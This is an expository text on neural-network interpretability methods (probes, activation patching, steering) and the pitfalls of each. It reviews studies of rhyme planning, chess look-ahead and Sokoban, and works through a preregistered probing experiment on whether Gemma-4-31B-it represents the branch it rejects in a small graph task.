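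In models with at least two billion weights, these directions also worked on sentences from other studies, including some that were impossible for different reasons, such as a baby about to be born with wings. They did at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. A network can encode a distinction that its output probabilities don't show clearly, which helps to explain why *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that those probabilities don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. The directions also tracked human opinion. For example, 5 per cent of people said that somebody could clean a cloud. A prediction based on the directions in Gemma 2 9B was 9 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for one based on sentence probability.

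These directions sort events by how likely or conceivable they are, not by whether they happened. "The coin is in the red box" is equally probable whether it is reported or supposed. Lee's probe for contradictions has the same limitation, because a false statement can be coherent.

Other work starts from directions that separate true statements from false ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that these directions can shift a great deal after a conversation in which the model plays a role. They shifted much less after the model told an openly fictional story, such as one about a civilisation inside the sun. This suggests that explicit fiction leaves the model's sorting of facts mostly intact, as we would expect if the model marked the story's events as not actual. But the researchers tried only two such stories, and the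 other, about a language model becoming conscious, shifted the directions somewhat more than the sun story did.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model can keep something in its activations that is unrelated to what it is writing. Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in another condition told them not to think about it. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on each word of the copied sentence matched a pattern associated with that word.

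The match was above the baseline for unrelated words in every model when it was told to think about the word, and weaker but still above the baseline in most models when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to think about it. Control prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced little or no difference. The pattern persisted to the final layer in the older Claude 3 models, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it faded before then, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote.

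This is close to off-line use, since the pattern is active while the model deals with something else. But the prompt contains the word "aquariums", and a pattern for a topic does not by itself represent a state of affairs, such as an aquarium standing in the hall. The instruction "don't think about aquariums" also activates the aquarium pattern, so finding a pattern for the green box would not show whether the model takes the coin to be there or has ruled that out.

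A direct test for a mark of actuality would have to stop the probe from relying on words like "if" and "would". The three-box puzzles allow this because they can be written in two versions. In the first, Mia makes the first swap, which is followed by "Suppose she had skipped it". In the second, she skips the first swap, which is followed by "Suppose she had made it". In the original puzzle, the coin is really in the green box and hypothetically in the red one in the first version, and the reverse in the second. Both versions mention making and skipping, and both contain a supposition. If a probe could identify which of the two boxes actually holds the coin, on sequences of swaps it had never seen, that would be evidence of a mark of actuality, which existing studies have not found.

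### When a probe finds nothing

Othello-GPT did represent the board, but in a form that the first linear probes were not trained to detect. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) reports a failure that is harder to explain. It studied eight models on conversations in which a user arranges things such as restaurant bookings and sometimes changes a detail. If the user asks for Tuesday and later for Wednesday, something should determine that Wednesday now applies before the model searches for a table.

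| What the probe had to read | Where it looked | Accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| A value the user had given | At the words that stated it | 96–99% |
| The same value | Just before the model wrote its search | 18–31% |
| The same value | One step later, after the experimenters supplied the name of the field | 62–94% |
| Which of two values is current | Just before the model wrote its search | 51–59% (guessing gives 50%) |

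On a second collection of conversations, the last figure was between 48 and 58 per cent, and probes with hidden layers did no better. Yet some models could do the task. When two conversations differed only in a final cue about which value applied, Llama 70B chose correctly in both 72 per cent of the time, although the weakest model did so only 3 per cent of the time. On items where the probe was wrong, three of the larger models still chose the right value between 76 and 82 per cent of the time. Dokme and Heck therefore conclude only that their readouts failed to expose the current value, not that the models lacked it.

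That restraint is justified, but the other rows allow a guess at what happened. The probes could read values almost perfectly at the original mentions. At the same position just before the search, they could also read which kinds of detail the user had specified. The value became readable as soon as the name of the field was in place. The network probably looks up "Wednesday" when it needs to write it, rather than carrying it forward through the conversation. Preventing later positions from drawing on the words that had stated a value reduced the share of correct values from 47–61 per cent to 20–24 per cent, which supports this explanation.

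If so, these models use the conversation much as Brooks's robots used the world, consulting it when they act instead of keeping an internal copy. The task doesn't force them to build one earlier, because the text stays available.

The same may be true of the boxes. If a probe at the end of the story can read the coin's starting box but not its final one, the first result is a positive control and the second is a real null result for that position. The tester should then repeat the measurement at the end of the prompt, once with a question about the coin and once with a question about the key. If the coin's final box is readable only when the question is about the coin, the network is working out the location on demand. The claim to test is then about a state that lasts for a few layers, not one that the network updates throughout the story.

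## Testing whether the network uses what can be read

Even if a probe can read the coin's final box from the activations at the end of the prompt, the network may not use that information to answer the question. Layers copy much information from one position in the text to another, and training does little to remove copies that no later layer uses. The same fact may also be stored in two places when the network uses only one of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler example, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although counting in twos takes no planning. To meet Harding's use criterion, an experimenter has to change the activations and check that the output changes as predicted.

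### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a network with those from another run. With the puzzle about Mia, it could go like this:

1. Run the network on the original text, in which the coin starts in the red box. Mia swaps red and blue, then green and blue, and the network answers "green".
2. Run it on an altered text in which the coin starts in the blue box and the key in the red one. The right answer is now "red". Save the activations.
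3. Run the original text again, but at one position and one layer, overwrite the activations with the saved ones. Let the later layers carry on from there.
4. Compare the answer with the prediction. If the network uses the coin's location at that site, it should now answer "red". "Blue" is wrong for both texts, so that answer would suggest that the patch had merely broken something.
5. Repeat the patch at other positions and layers.

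Comparing sites is necessary because some patches work in almost any network. In the first layers, patching the colour words in the opening sentence is much the same as editing the text. In the last layers, patching the final token is much the same as editing the answer. The full stop at the end of the story, in the middle layers, is a more informative site because the token is the same in both texts and the network is not yet producing the answer.

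A successful patch there still doesn't show what the full stop holds. It might hold the coin's final box, or only its starting box, with the network working out the rest once it reaches the question. Patching from another altered text can distinguish these possibilities. In this text, the coin starts in blue and Mia swaps red and blue, then red and green, so the coin ends in green as it did originally. If the full stop holds the final box, the answer should stay "green". If it holds the starting box, the network will apply the original swaps to a coin that starts in blue, and answer "red".

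Experimenters usually report how often the patched network gives the predicted answer, or the change in that answer's log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability.

### Steering and removal

Steering adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. To turn a line that rhymes with "sick" into one that rhymes with "pain", an experimenter can compute

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}}),$$

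where each $\bar{h}$ is an average over many lines with that rhyme and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Removal, or ablation, sets activations to zero or to an average value.

| Intervention | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The difference between two real inputs, as it appears at this site, is enough to change the output | Which of the differences between the inputs did the work |
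| Steering | Pushing the activations in this direction changes the output as predicted | Whether the network makes such a push itself, at anything like this strength |
| Removal | The network needed something at this site | What it needed, since any damage can lower a score |

### A rhyme that can be read but not always used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and patching on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Each model received the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and wrote the second, such as "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. If a model selects a rhyme before it starts the second line, the line break is a natural place to look for that information.

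Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line, and tested them on 200 more. As a negative control, they trained similar probes on general text to predict a token some distance ahead. These got worse with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. The couplet probes at the line break did far better. They also did better than probes at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3 the line break's advantage over the first token grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion weights, but clear in the largest.

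The control shows that probes cannot usually read a token eight places ahead. It is less useful for testing whether the line break holds a plan, because general text seldom contains a word that fixes the sound of a later one. In the couplet, "fright" does fix the sound of a later word, so a probe can succeed by reading only a copy of that sound. Ma and Rui recognise that the line break might pick up this copy without anything later using it.

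For the patching, they wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the "fright" line with activations from the "fear" line at one position, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". They drew 20 continuations for each pair. One patched continuation was "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the results when they replaced the activations at every layer.

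| Model | Altered rhyme after patching the last word of the first line | Altered rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in this model, patching the last word before the line break had a strong effect in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. The effect of patching the line break rose at the same point and peaked at layer 33, where the altered rhyme appeared at a rate of 0.63 (95 per cent interval 0.48 to 0.78). Patching the comma between the two positions had almost no effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word worked throughout the network, but patching the line break did not work at any layer.

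They then traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information between positions, and each divides its attention among the positions it can draw on. At the line break, three heads in layers 28 and 30 gave at least 95 per cent of their attention to the last word. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of the top five together produced the altered rhyme 46 per cent of the time.

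In a stricter version, Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word through these heads. They ran the original text with only the last word's activations replaced and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise untouched run, which produced the altered rhyme 57 per cent of the time. This was 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

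Replacing the last word's activations with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the altered rhyme, so the results of patching the last word are not a general effect of disturbing the network. Ma and Rui report these controls only for the last word. The closest equivalent control for the line break is the random heads. Steering gave similar results to patching. Steering at the line break worked 85 to 95 per cent of the time between layers 30 and 40 in Gemma-3-27B, but had hardly any effect in the other two large models.

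When Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B produce a rhyme, they go back to the word "fright", which is still in the text, so they don't need a stand-in for it. Probes alone would have suggested that all three large models, including Gemma-3-27B, had the same plan. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may encode only the sound of a word from the first line. The word that will complete the couplet is absent in a stronger sense, because it has not been written yet.

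### Words the model has not written yet

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words before writing the line that will end in one. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained an auxiliary network to break the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing the "rabbit" feature there could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changes the words leading up to the rhyme.

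*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the original test of position. The Anthropic team suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the line break held more than a copied sound. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the auxiliary network are private.

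Jacopin tried a similar test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Interventions had a detectable effect on the rhyme only at or right next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Random directions were also most effective there, as one would expect if patching at that point amounts to editing the answer. When Jacopin steered at the line break, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the activations at the line break produced the altered rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. These models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results are compatible with those for Haiku. The smaller models in Ma and Rui's study didn't rely on the line break either.

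Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Another research group, using a different main method, also singled out Gemma3 27B.

Maar and colleagues, like Hanna and Ameisen, distinguish forward planning, in which an inner state causes a later word, from backward planning, in which that state also shapes the words leading up to it. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to complete what was left. Every model restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been shaped to lead to it. In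 lines that the models wrote under steering, the earlier words led to the new rhyme sound about as well.

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter comparison on Qwen3 models and found little backward planning in couplets. They steered the model towards a new rhyme and let it complete two versions of the second line, one written under steering and one without. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the steered wording had not helped. Their analysis of the network suggests that the model starts the second line with little preparation and, near the end, takes the sound it needs from the end of the first line.

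Both results could be right if models prepare for a rhyme over a few words rather than a whole line. When Maar and colleagues steered a line towards "-ight", it ended "bathed in a golden light", and the model may have prepared for the rhyme mostly by choosing "golden". Hanna and Ameisen also found a few cases in their largest model where a feature for "night" became active before the phrase "in the night".

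Their clearest evidence of planning comes from a shorter task. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "a" or "an" before "accountant", which does not appear in the prompt. Models with up to 1.7 billion weights always wrote "a". Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word in the largest model's activations and, more weakly, in those of the middle-sized models. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly predicted it. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had wrongly predicted another word, while boosting random features did not. The effect became much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the planned word acts mainly through later steps that promote the right article. One result fits this account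 less well, because steering with the same features often made models write the planned word but seldom made them write "a" or "an" first.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the question mark changed the article ("a" or "an") before an answer in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence of a plan because their steering vector is the average difference between, for example, questions about a heart and questions about an eye. Adding it may therefore change which question the network is answering.

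### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

When a network plays a board game, its input contains no words that name a future move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the study used the network without that search. The network processes the current board once and gives a probability for each legal move. It has a separate list of activations for every square.

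Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Patching required an altered board for each puzzle, so they made many small random changes, such as removing a piece, and kept those that greatly changed Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker version. This made it more likely that the patches would disturb look-ahead rather than a crude rule about the current position.

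They patched one square at a time and found that the square where the player's following move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. This comparison left out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, because patching those comes close to editing the input or the answer.

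One attention head often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight linking these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe could also predict where the player's move after next would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. Because the probe, the patches and the attention weight all involve the same square, they support each other better than three unrelated results would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the result to as many as seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers alternative lines, although both findings depend heavily on the position.

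A network can also use a future state internally without acting on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output did not. The tests by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network was still looking ahead. Its last layers shifted towards safer moves, and the correct moves were often sacrifices. Steering against one of these safety preferences recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the network failed to represent the right future, and a patch that changes the log odds but not the chosen move may reveal a state whose effect is usually overridden by other parts of the computation.

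In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They then built levels with a short and a long route, and used the probes' vectors to steer the network towards the long one. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts on the player's route and 56 to 81 per cent on a box's route, depending on the layer. Random vectors worked in about 30 per cent of attempts on the player's route, so this kind of test needs a random baseline.

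Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on hard levels and got a different result for the player's moves.

| What the probe reads | Probe score (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that changed behaviour as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |

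The player's future direction is fairly easy to read, but editing it has little effect on what the network does. One possible reason is that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and derives the player's steps from them. Another is that Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit, whereas Bush and colleagues also blocked the squares along the short route. A small edit may therefore have little effect because it changes only part of the representation. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits made the network act at random.

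### When a successful patch misleads

A patch can create activations that no real input would produce. Suppose a layer has two activations and real inputs always give points within 5 units of zero. The points (4, 1) and (1, 4) both qualify, but copying the first number of (4, 1) into (1, 4) gives (4, 4), which is about 5.7 units from zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that this can happen in a simple case and finds this kind of displacement in several common interventions. Replacing all the activations at a position avoids this problem at that position, but the result may still conflict with the rest of the text, as when the line break carries "fear" and the last word carries "fright".

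Unusual activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they are a problem if they activate a route that the network never normally uses and that happens to give the predicted answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts, so they could identify exactly which interventions succeeded by activating one. Measuring how far the patched activations were from normal ones didn't work as a safeguard. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying the false successes.

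Liu and Chen's own test keeps each unit later in the network within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer remains. This worked well when a planted route pushed individual units out of their usual range, and much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one kind of intervention depended on such units in about 30 per cent of its successes on a grammar task. Liu and Chen had trained that intervention to change the answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information. An intervention optimised to succeed needs more checking than a plain patch, because the optimisation may find a route that the network doesn't use.

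Backup pathways can cause the opposite error, where removing a part that the network uses seems to change almost nothing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when an experimenter removes an earlier part of a language model during factual recall, later parts compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation across model sizes and families, but it was imperfect, and a small loss usually remained.

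Patching the five heads in Gemma-3-27B one at a time would similarly have suggested, wrongly, that none mattered. Information can also bypass the site that an experimenter changes. Maar and colleagues think this is why steering at the line break is slightly weaker than steering at the last word, even in the two models where both work. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B might likewise have a usable copy of the rhyme at the line break that they don't need while "fright" is available. A tester could check this by blocking the second line's access to the first line's last word, seeing whether the rhymes survive, and then patching the line break with the block still in place.

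Samples from the same pair of prompts are not independent, so 100 samples from five pairs provide less evidence than 100 independent tests would. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the rate of altered rhymes ranged from 0.40 for one pair to 0.90 for another. Treating the samples as independent would give an interval of about 0.54 to 0.72. Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs instead, which is why their interval is wider, and with only five pairs even that may be too narrow. The difference between 0.63 and almost zero is far too large to be explained by the choice of pairs, but five pairs are too few to show whether the effect holds for most rhymes or only some. The three-box template can supply many more pairs, but the tester should treat all items with the same sequence of swaps as one unit when calculating the interval.

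## A full test worked through: the path the model did not choose

An option that a network does not choose never appears in its output, so an experimenter cannot check a reading of the activations against later output, as they can with a planned rhyme or chess move. In November 2026, Sion published a series of experiments on whether Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, represents such an option just before it answers. The experiments did not settle the question, but they make a good worked example because the paper records each flaw in the design, how it was discovered and what replaced it.

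### A graph with two branches

Each item in the experiments is a small graph. Here is one with invented names:

- Action A leads to moss, then fern, then reed, then oak, which pays 9.
- Action B leads to slate, then flint, then chalk, then marble, which pays 2.

The prompt lists the rewards and gives each step as a separate rule, such as "flint leads to chalk", but it never includes a whole path. The model must reply with a single letter, and the correct one here is A. The plants and stones make the branches easy to tell apart, but the real graphs use arbitrary labels that don't show which branch they belong to.

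Sion first planned to look for the last state on the rejected branch, marble. An audit of 300 pilot graphs showed that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program could identify it every time by finding the smallest number in the text, without following any rules. Before recording any activations, Sion replaced this target with the second state on the rejected branch, flint. The probe had to pick out flint from the six states between the actions and the rewards.

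Flint is harder to find, but a program can still find it by starting at the lowest reward and following the rules backwards, from marble to chalk to flint. Success would therefore not show that the network had run forward from B.

Networks may naturally choose a path by working backwards from the goal. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million weights to find paths through trees of 16 points. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data. It did this by copying the goal to the last position in the text and then climbing one step towards the root in each later layer. In our example, a network using this method would start at oak, pass through reed, fern and moss, and arrive at A. It would never need to represent that flint comes after slate. For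 longer paths, though, the same network also worked backwards from other points in parallel, so it may have computed stretches of path that it didn't use. The small networks that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained also kept information about a route they did not take, but that route was as good as the one they took.

### Can the model choose correctly?

If a model picks A or B at random, we have little reason to think it worked out either path. Sion therefore screened four models on the shortest graphs, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

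| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 55% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 100% |

In a second check, Gemma got all 60 short graphs right and 48 of the 60 graphs that were as long as the example. The main test used the longer graphs and kept only those where Gemma had chosen correctly.

That filter lets some lucky guesses through. Suppose Gemma solves some of the long graphs and guesses on the rest. To get 80 per cent right, it must solve 60 per cent and guess correctly on another 20 per cent, so a quarter of its correct choices would be luck. A probe could fail on the guessed graphs because the model had not worked them out.

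### The preregistered test

Sion preregistered the main test, that is, fixed the method and the criterion for success before seeing the data. Sion used one set of 4,800 graphs to develop the probe and kept a second set of the same size sealed until the probe was final, then analysed that set once. Each set contained 300 families, each with 16 variants of one graph.

The probe gave each candidate label $c$ a score,

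$$s(c) = z^\top U V^\top e(c),$$

and chose the label with the highest one. Here $z$ is the list of 5,376 activations at the last token before the answer, and $U$ and $V$ are tables of numbers that the probe learns. The list $e(c)$, called the key, represents the label. In this first version, the key for "flint" was the list of numbers that Gemma assigns to the word before it has read any context.

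The test used pairs of graphs with the same best action but different rejected branches. In the example's paired graph, B might lead to slate, then chalk, then flint, which makes chalk the right answer. A pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both graphs. With six candidates, two independent guesses would succeed in $1/36$ of pairs, or about 0.028.

| Source of the prediction | Pairs with both answers right |
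|---|---|
| The probe | 0.020 |
| A probe on the average of the prompt's word embeddings | 0.000 |
| The same kind of probe, trained on shuffled answers | 0.020 |
| Probes for four other states, followed by elimination | about 0.020 |
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's choice | 0.195 |

To pass, the probe had to beat all four alternatives, with the 95 per cent interval for each difference entirely above zero. On 293 pairs from 200 families, it beat only the average of the embeddings. The text features beat the probe by 0.174 (interval 0.129 to 0.220), even though they do not trace a path across several rules. Comparing the probe only with guessing would not have shown how well simple cues in the text predict the target.

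Subtracting the text features' score from the activations' score can also hide information that the activations add. If the text features get 20 pairs right out of 100, and the activations get 10 right, all of them pairs that the text features miss, subtraction gives minus 10. But a probe with access to both could get 30, so the activations add 10. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) recommend this second comparison, in which both probes receive the baseline's information and only one also receives the activations. When they applied it to parts of speech in the language model RoBERTa, they found that information the word alone does not supply lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. This comparison would probably not have changed the result for the first flint probe, which did no better than one trained on shuffled answers.

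### An instrument that could not read labels

After the failure, Sion went back to the development graphs and tested the probe on an easier task. The prompt states that action A leads to moss, and a simple program can find this in the text, but the probe was close to chance at naming moss. Linear probes on the activations predicted which action Gemma would choose with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer. The recorded activations were therefore informative, but the original probe could not connect them to labels. Its failure to find flint is very weak evidence about whether Gemma represented flint.

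Research on how models look things up in a text suggests a possible reason. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked questions such as who loves pie. They swapped last-token activations between prompts and found that the models locate an answer by its place in the list, by the word paired with it, and by a direct pointer to the answer. If Gemma's last token holds something like "the state in the fifth rule", a key made from the word "flint" in isolation would not match it. Sion did not test this explanation.

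The next version used keys with context, so the key for "flint" was now the list of activations at that word in the rule "slate leads to flint", after the network had read the earlier part of the prompt. The new probe identified moss with about 96% accuracy. In 68.8% of graph pairs, it found the second state on the rejected branch in both graphs.

There is a simpler way to get this apparently positive result. Only two states in the example, fern and flint, lie two steps from the start, so identifying fern as the one on the chosen branch also identifies flint as the other. Sion built a control that predicted the chosen state and then named the other. It scored 0.818 on the pairs, higher than the probe.

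The control means that no score on this task could show that the activations carry separate information about the rejected branch, though it doesn't prove that the probe worked by elimination. Sion had already prepared a new confirmatory test but called it off.

A larger sample would not have helped. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes ordinary estimation error from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. More data reduces estimation error but not non-identifiability. The paper proposes addressing non-identifiability by narrowing the range of permitted explanations or by asking questions to which those explanations imply different answers. Sion needed new graphs to ask such a question.

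### Paired worlds

In the new graphs, each branch forks after its first state. Slate leads to both flint and shale. One of them leads on to the reward, and the other leads to a dead end after the same number of steps. The probe has to identify the one that leads to the reward. The two graphs in a pair, which the paper calls worlds, look like this:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rules | Slate leads to flint. Slate leads to shale. | The same |
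| Changed rules | Flint leads to chalk. Shale leads to clay. | Shale leads to chalk. Flint leads to clay. |
| Other rules | Chalk leads to marble, which pays 2. Clay leads to sand, a dead end. | The same |
| Best action | A | A |
| State that leads to the reward | Flint | Shale |

Every label occurs equally often in both worlds. Earlier drafts had shorter dead ends, so a program could identify the continuing path by counting labels. Sion found one such shortcut among the second states, then another among the third, and lengthened the dead ends to remove both.

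The order of the rules matters too, because a language model's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. If the changed rules come after "slate leads to flint" and "slate leads to shale", the keys taken from those two rules must be identical in both worlds. Sion checked the saved activations of 1,000 such pairs and found the keys identical to the last bit.

This lets us prove that elimination cannot work. Let $x$ be everything that stays fixed across a pair, namely the model's choice, the two candidates and their keys. A deterministic decoder $g$ that takes only $x$ as input gives the same answer $g(x)$ in both worlds. The right answer is flint in one world and shale in the other, so $g$ is right at most once per pair. Over $n$ pairs, it gets at most $n$ of $2n$ answers right, so its accuracy is at most 0.5.

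Randomness doesn't help. Suppose the decoder answers "flint" with probability $p$ and "shale" with probability $q$. These probabilities are the same in both worlds, because $x$ is, so its expected accuracy over the pair is

$$\frac{p+q}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

A probe that reliably scores above 0.5 on late pairs must therefore be using a difference between the worlds' activations at the last token, because nothing else it receives differs between them. The proof doesn't show how the network produced that difference. The network might have traced the path forwards from B or backwards from marble, or recorded some other relation among the rules. The proof also requires complete pairs. If an experimenter excludes a world because the model chose wrongly, they must also exclude its partner, or a decoder that always gives one answer could score above 0.5 because of the imbalance.

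These pairs change the target and hold the suspected cues fixed. It is also useful to change a cue and hold the target fixed. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses' in data where gender matched occupation 90 per cent of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically as accurate as the best one, yet editing only the person's gender shifted their occupation scores by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Training on data without the correlation removed most of this effect. In the graphs, a tester could reorder the rules without changing any path and check whether the probe's output stays the same.

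### Why chance was not one in four

Sion first planned to count a pair as a success when the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.25. That is the product of two chances of one half, but the product is correct only if being right in one world is independent of being right in the other. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be 1 when the probe is right in the first and second world and 0 when it is wrong. For a probe that knows nothing and is right half the time in each,

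$$P(\text{both right}) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \text{Cov}(R_1, R_2).$$

| Behaviour of a probe that knows nothing | Accuracy per world | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the same answer in both worlds | 0.5 | 0 |
| Its two answers are independent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| It gives opposite answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The opposite answers are plausible because the two prompts differ. The activations at the last token probably differ slightly too, and a probe may switch its answer in response, even if it can't detect which answer is right for which prompt. Half the time it will get both worlds right by luck, and the other half it will get both wrong. In a simulation of this case, the original rule led to a reported discovery every time.

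The corrected rule scores each world separately and compares the average with 0.5. To test for significance, it subtracts 0.5 from each family's average score. If the probe does no better than chance, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. In 5,000 simulated datasets for each case, the new rule gave false positives 2.5 per cent of the time for independent answers and 2.2 per cent for opposite ones, close to the intended 2.5. Sion made this correction before recording activations on the new graphs.

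### What the repaired test found

In the first run, on 2,000 worlds, the probe scored 0.479 on the rejected branch, slightly below chance. Sion did not count this as a negative result, because the probe had also failed a positive control, which was to identify the first state on the chosen branch (moss in the example) from twelve candidates. It scored 0.399 on the control and needed 0.80 to pass.

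Part of the problem was that the procedure had chosen layer 56 by how well the probe found the rejected continuation. Those scores were all near chance, so the choice was close to random. At layer 40, the control score rose to 0.752. More training graphs also helped. Sion therefore generated 3,000 more worlds, chose the layer using only the control score, and evaluated the probe on 200 families not used to train it or choose the layer.

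| What the probe had to find | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, out of twelve | 0.886 | 0.855–0.915 |
| The state that leads to the reward on the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.720–0.795 |
| The same on the rejected branch, changed rules late | 0.521 | 0.480–0.557 |
| The same on the rejected branch, changed rules early | 0.703 | 0.648–0.758 |

Both controls passed. On late pairs, the result for the rejected branch was compatible with guessing ($p = 0.18$, from 141 families).

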